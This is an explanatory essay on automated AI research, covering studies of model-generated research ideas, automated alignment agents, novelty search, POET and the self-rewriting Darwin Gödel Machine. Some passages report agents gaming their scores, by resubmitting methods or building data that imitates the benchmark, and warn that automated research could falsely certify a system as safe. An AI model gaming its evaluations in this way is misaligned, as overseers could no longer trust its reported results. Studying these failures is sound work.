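Even experts find that choice difficult. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had written 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the written ideas. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent an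 average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
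| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterward, their scores fell significantly more and ended slightly lower, but there were so few projects that this final difference could be chance.

The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote of a model's idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simpler one, and noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

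Differences in how people carried out the ideas probably don't explain the result. Those who worked on the model's ideas spent less time (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. Six of the model's ideas called for human volunteers to judge the output, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save money. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

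Silver and Sutton worry that experts who judge ideas in advance will reject good ones. In this study, the experts instead approved weak ones. The people who wrote the human ideas hadn't tested them either, yet most of their scores held up, perhaps because these people had spent years running similar experiments, including failed ones that were never published. The study covered only prompting methods, though, and current models may propose better ideas.

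### Learning from the results

A model can also learn from results like these. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code and runs them on many chips at once. In one version, an evolutionary search used the results to guide the next ideas, much as FunSearch did. Within ten rounds it found a method for further training a pretrained model, which scored 69.4% versus 48.0% for a standard reinforcement learning method. It also found a pretraining recipe that took 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, learns from similar tests.

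In another version, reinforcement learning changed the weights of the model that proposed the ideas. This improved the model's average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas that usually worked. Yue and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where training made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Losing range matters more in research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones.

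Testing every idea takes a lot of computing, so *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model mostly on results that a second model predicts. This needs fewer real experiments, but the feedback is only as accurate as the predictions. The trained model might also learn to propose ideas whose results the second model overestimates.

### How well models choose experiments

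A model might do badly at research because it chooses poor experiments or because it writes poor code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these two causes. The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, the Coder, always uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write and run the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 and must end within 120 hours. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in training data.

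They also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. A model's efficiency is

hours of computation the expert needed / hours of computation the model needed

with both counted up to the point where each reached the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the model's efficiency is 2.

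Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied greatly between tasks. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the 2.3 average. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

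The gains in final scores were less dramatic. Measured as improvement over a deliberately weak solution, the scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress slows late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches 97% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that always scores about 3% higher than the expert would match that final score in 20 hours and count as twice as efficient.

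Older models had the same Coder, chip and time, but did far worse. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, meaning the best expert needed only about 7% of o1's computation to match its result. It often got stuck adjusting the settings of its first working solution. Being able to run tests is not enough if a model can't think of useful ones. The comparison can't show whether the newer models learned this skill from text or from reinforcement learning.

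More reasoning seems to replace some experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 was more efficient when it reasoned longer. One version had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, unless it had already written 200,000 tokens. It often predicted numerical results in advance and wrote down which results would make it stop an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, although the confidence interval includes no improvement.

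Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Another Claude model searched the literature to judge how original 540 of the models' final submissions were. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a part that was missing from the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either, so the tasks may not have required invention or allowed enough time for it. The result therefore may not support the view that models only rearrange what they have read.

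### Alignment failures that have a score

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some failures, such as deceiving or flattering users, have public benchmarks that measure how often they happen. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten such failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

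Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. Once another model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

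(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't win by doing well on one benchmark and achieving nothing on the others. A further check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, with the lowest figure for flattery and the highest for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. The agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests, since for all ten failures the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

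For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The people also submitted just 30 ideas for seven of the failures, about four per failure, while the agents proposed an average of 166 methods per failure. If the two groups' ideas had been equally good, the agents would still have had the best one about 98% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of testing many ideas quickly than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Agents that started from a human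 idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the starting point may not matter much when feedback is this fast.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a similar result in an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on one problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on the correct answers. The project took 800 hours of agents' work and cost about $18,000.

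### Judging proposals that nobody has run

Much of alignment research has no such score, especially when it concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least judge which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points above the other.

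Models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Almost all the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the best on general tests of agents.

Some of this failure comes from misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they did anyway. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points.

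The experts' labels are noisy too. Before the discussions, and with no selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. The reply was that giving models more time to reason is a fairer equivalent, and this did raise Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of the experts' disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. An experiment could settle many of these factual disagreements.

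But nobody ran these proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. In Si and colleagues' study, scores given before the experiments were mostly only weakly related to scores given afterwards. A model could therefore match the experts perfectly and still be poor at choosing research that works. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but not its specific approaches. Some of the approaches that nobody published may still have been good.

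### Whether measurable results explain the difference

Models beat experts in TasteVal and in Chen and colleagues' study, both of which scored every idea, but lost to them in TASTE, which gave no scores. That fits the claim about feedback, but the studies differ in other ways. TasteVal used tasks designed to be scored quickly and with little noise, and both studies in which models won allowed many attempts, while TASTE allowed a single judgement. Companies can also train models more easily on problems with checkable answers, so the models may already have been better trained for that kind of work.

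A smaller experiment in TasteVal gives a cleaner comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores from the Researcher on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop, but both are in the direction we would expect if the claim were true. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the hidden ones. Opus 5.0 often found public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the real ones. A good enough model can therefore supply some of the missing feedback itself.

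Agents can also exploit the score they are given. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a project where an agent spent some of its time gaming the score, which the researcher in charge missed despite knowing the task well.

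*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The risk is greatest where no benchmark can expose a mistake and the people checking the research are likely to miss it.

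## Open-ended search without a fixed goal

The agents that did well at AI research were all trying to raise a score. Some researchers argue that such feedback can hold a search back even when it is accurate and nobody games it, because the steps that lead to a discovery often don't look like progress. Bernhard Riemann's 1854 geometry of curved spaces did not improve predictions about gravity for decades, so a search scored on explaining gravity would have dropped it before Einstein needed it in 1912.

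Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if rewarding closeness to the goal leads the search into a dead end. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out, so that they have to push them further in first. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that this gets worse with more ambitious goals, because scores then give less information about which direction to take.

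### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm starts with very simple networks, makes altered copies of those that score best, and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the goal-directed version, a network scores higher the closer its robot finishes to the goal, measured in a straight line. The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal, and the route that reaches it first goes through places that score much worse.

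Novelty search uses the same algorithm but ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far it finished from where other robots finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), added up over the k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ

Here x is the robot's final position, and dist is the squared distance between two final positions. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusually novel when they first appeared. If ρ is above a threshold, the new robot joins the archive.

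Suppose k is 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 2 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. One that finishes in an empty corridor, at distances of 10, 12 and 15, has a novelty of about 156, so the algorithm will copy it even if it is much further from the goal. Once many robots have finished in that corridor, finishing there is no longer novel, and the algorithm favours robots that finish elsewhere. The program uses the goal only to stop the search when a robot reaches it.

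| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, distance to the goal guided the search no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, goal-directed search needed about three times as many attempts as novelty search. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for robots selected for distance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a still more deceptive maze that goal-directed search never solved in 100 runs. Novelty search solved it 48 times, and a variant that rewards departing from the search's recent trend solved it 67 times.

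The maze with missing walls shows the main weakness of novelty search. Robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. The method also depends on how the researchers describe behaviour. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Describing robots by their final position worked well because the researchers already knew that the task was to reach a place, so their choice relied on some knowledge of the goal.

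Novelty search also needs feedback from the world, because only a simulation can show where a robot finishes. The method is evidence that feedback may not be enough if a search uses it only to measure progress towards one goal.

### POET: inventing the problems too

People still had to design the maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that generates problems while it solves them. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and POET pairs each course with a neural network that controls the walker. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three steps.

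First, POET makes new courses by randomly changing ones that a walker can already nearly complete, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if an existing walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as solving the course. This excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. POET also prefers courses unlike earlier ones. Second, it trains each network on its own course. Third, it tries the networks on one another's courses and replaces a course's network if another one does better there. About half of these replacement attempts succeeded.

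One transfer shows why this helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch, which worked well enough that further training never changed it. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, which someone training a walker for flat ground would be unlikely to add. Crouching made the walker stumble on this course, so it learned to stand up. When POET moved the upright walker back to flat ground, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the croucher.

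Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new networks from scratch on each one, five times. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle and stay there. The researchers also tried a curriculum that started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards the target course, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but not for the other two. POET solved no courses at the hardest level when the researchers turned off transfers.

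This comparison favours POET because it used courses POET had already solved. It doesn't show how often POET would solve a course chosen beforehand, and Wang and colleagues say POET can't guarantee solving one. But the obvious plan failed, which is good evidence that the useful intermediate steps were hard to plan.

POET could vary only the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness, so it could never have produced a ladder. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. According to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, even evolutionary algorithms designed to be creative soon stop finding new things, whereas natural evolution has kept producing them for billions of years.

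### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise by adding an observer who tries to predict what comes next. The observer has seen the system's first t outputs and predicts a later output, number T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E means the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

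- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition requires that, however many outputs the observer has seen, some later output will be harder to predict. The learnability condition requires that seeing more of the earlier outputs always makes a later one easier to predict. Suppose an engineering student has studied ten of a machine's aircraft designs. The student might predict the twentieth badly and the fiftieth worse, but would predict the fiftieth much better after studying forty. A mouse would learn nothing from the designs, and an alien who knew everything about aircraft would find none of them new, so the machine is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

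Random noise fails this definition. On a television that shows only static, every frame comes from the same distribution, so later frames aren't expected to be harder to predict than earlier ones, and there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, each switch brings something new, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

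A solved game such as noughts and crosses, where perfect play always ends in a draw, also fails. An observer who has learned all the perfect strategies can already predict games between perfect players as well as possible. Later games are no harder to predict, and watching them doesn't improve the predictions.

Go is far from solved, and Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, who keep seeing new strategies and can learn from them. But AlphaGo can't discover anything outside Go, and the attacks on KataGo showed that self-play can leave gaps even inside the game. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month and then levelled off.

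Hughes and colleagues argue that larger collections of static text are unlikely to make a model open-ended. In their view, it will have to create explanations and refute them against some source of evidence. But they also suggest that a fixed text such as Wikipedia could remain both novel and learnable for a person who reads the articles in a well-chosen order, until the person's memory fills up. A language model has already read the articles, so it would find much less novelty in them. Still, reading a text doesn't mean working out everything that follows from it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 surprised experts who knew the same literature, so reasoning can keep producing novelty after the reading is done.

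### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to programming agents. Its name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The system starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. Another language model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent makes by editing its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

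An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its direct descendants that work. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to choose the weaker but less explored agent. Every agent has some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task.

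The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems to fix in real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
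| No archive, always changing the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changing the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it is a weak baseline because one bad change damages every later agent. A version that always modifies the best agent so far is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that exploring weaker agents added about ten percentage points on SWE-bench. The winning agent's history supports this, since two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents and would have been discarded by a search that kept only improvements.

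The exact scores should be read with some caution. The winning agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks but only 30.7% of the full test. With so few tasks, luck can easily move a score by six points, and choosing the highest scorer favours lucky agents. Still, the improvements carried over to another test and another language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as many tasks as the first agent. When the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same new model.

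Several later systems build on this design. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants as well as its own. This directly measures an agent's value as a stepping stone, but only after the system has produced some descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their changes, which was partly fixed in the original, and extends the method beyond programming. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later scores of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. These systems used different language models, so the figures don't show how much the search methods have improved.

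The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is open-ended, but its goal, a higher score on a programming test, never changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, goes a little further by evolving a reviewer alongside the programmer, but it still relies on the programming test for the final judgment.

### Changing the question

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose letting a system revise its own goal. In an ordinary AI task, they say, people supply the problem, its representation, the objective, the tools, and the evaluator that judges the answer. A discovery system would be able to change any of these. For example, if two explanations fit every measurement, it should look for a different measurement instead of generating more explanations. The researchers reason that no amount of search can find a variable that the representation leaves out.

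Yang and colleagues think current models lack three skills: finding a question worth asking, choosing the variables to describe it with, and working out what to revise when a result is unexpected. Their main evidence is GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. Robots and people test the peptides, and over five rounds the results changed which targets the system pursued, which tests it chose and how it explained the effects. That is a wider use of feedback than choosing the next mixture of ingredients, but GALILEO works in one field, and they don't present it as proof that a general system is possible.

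A danger of this proposal is that a system able to change its own evaluator can choose an easier one. Agents already exploit fixed scores. Yang and colleagues respond that only outside evidence should validate a discovery, not a model's confidence or agreement among its parts. They say this evidence can come from a laboratory, a simulation or a formal system, as long as the model can't choose the result. Their approach therefore relies more on outside feedback than one with a fixed goal does.

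### Who decides what is interesting

A search without a goal needs another way to avoid wasted effort. Novelty alone isn't enough, as the robots outside the maze showed. Requiring that a task be learnable helps, but an agent that has learned to stack three blocks can go on learning to stack four, five and six without learning anything important.

People can make the judgement themselves, though they can't look at millions of candidates. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the pictures gradually came to look like recognisable things. When researchers set some of these pictures as goals for the same evolutionary algorithm, it couldn't find them again.

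*OMNI* (2023), by several of the researchers who developed POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The training algorithm favours tasks that the model judges interesting and that the agent is currently getting better at. Nobody has a formula for "interesting", but a language model can imitate people's judgement because it was trained on their writing, which contains many examples of what they found worth doing. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the code for new tasks. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether the new task is different enough to keep.

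Sutton presents imitation of people as a poor substitute for learning from experience. In OMNI, however, imitation helps judge whether an idea is worth trying, which is hard to learn from experience because an experiment can only show whether the idea works. A model trained on static text may therefore be most useful for choosing which ideas to test, even if feedback is needed to find out whether they work.

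The risk is the prejudgement Silver and Sutton warn about, since a judge trained on human opinion might well have rejected move 37. Current models are also poor at matching experts' views of which safety research is worth doing. A reliable test can only partly correct for a poor judge, because it catches bad ideas the judge approved but is never run on the good ideas it rejected. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for picking agents suggests a partial remedy, which is to let the judge lower an idea's chance of being tried, but never to zero.

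### Training on preferences narrows the range of ideas

Language models also supply many of the ideas in these searches, and the training that makes them helpful tends to make their ideas more alike. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

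p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability, r is the rating and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model offers five kinds of idea equally often, and people rate one kind a single point higher than the rest. With β = 0.5, that kind's share rises from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 93%. The raters had only a mild preference, but the model now says nearly the same thing every time.

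Experiments have found this narrowing. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained to imitate good answers with models also trained on human preferences. The models trained on preferences did better on unfamiliar requests, but their answers were much less varied. That year, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write essays with help from either GPT-3 or a version of it trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike when they used the feedback-trained version, but not when they used GPT-3.

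The effect may extend to research ideas. Before their study on carrying out ideas, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. They didn't test the model without its preference training, so some of the repetition may have another cause. Training on checkable answers can narrow a model too, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

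An archive of earlier programs partly offsets a model's tendency to repeat itself. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep starting from different programs in the archive, so even a model that suggests similar changes each time applies them to different programs.

Variety in a model's ideas matters more when more of them can be tested. Suppose one model's ideas are all different and each has a 1% chance of working, while another model always proposes the same idea, which has a 20% chance. With one test, the second model is 20 times as likely to succeed. With 100 tests, the first has a 63% chance of at least one success, while the second still has a 20% chance. The first model is therefore more useful to a mathematician with a fast proof checker than to a doctor who can run only one clinical trial, who would do better with the second.
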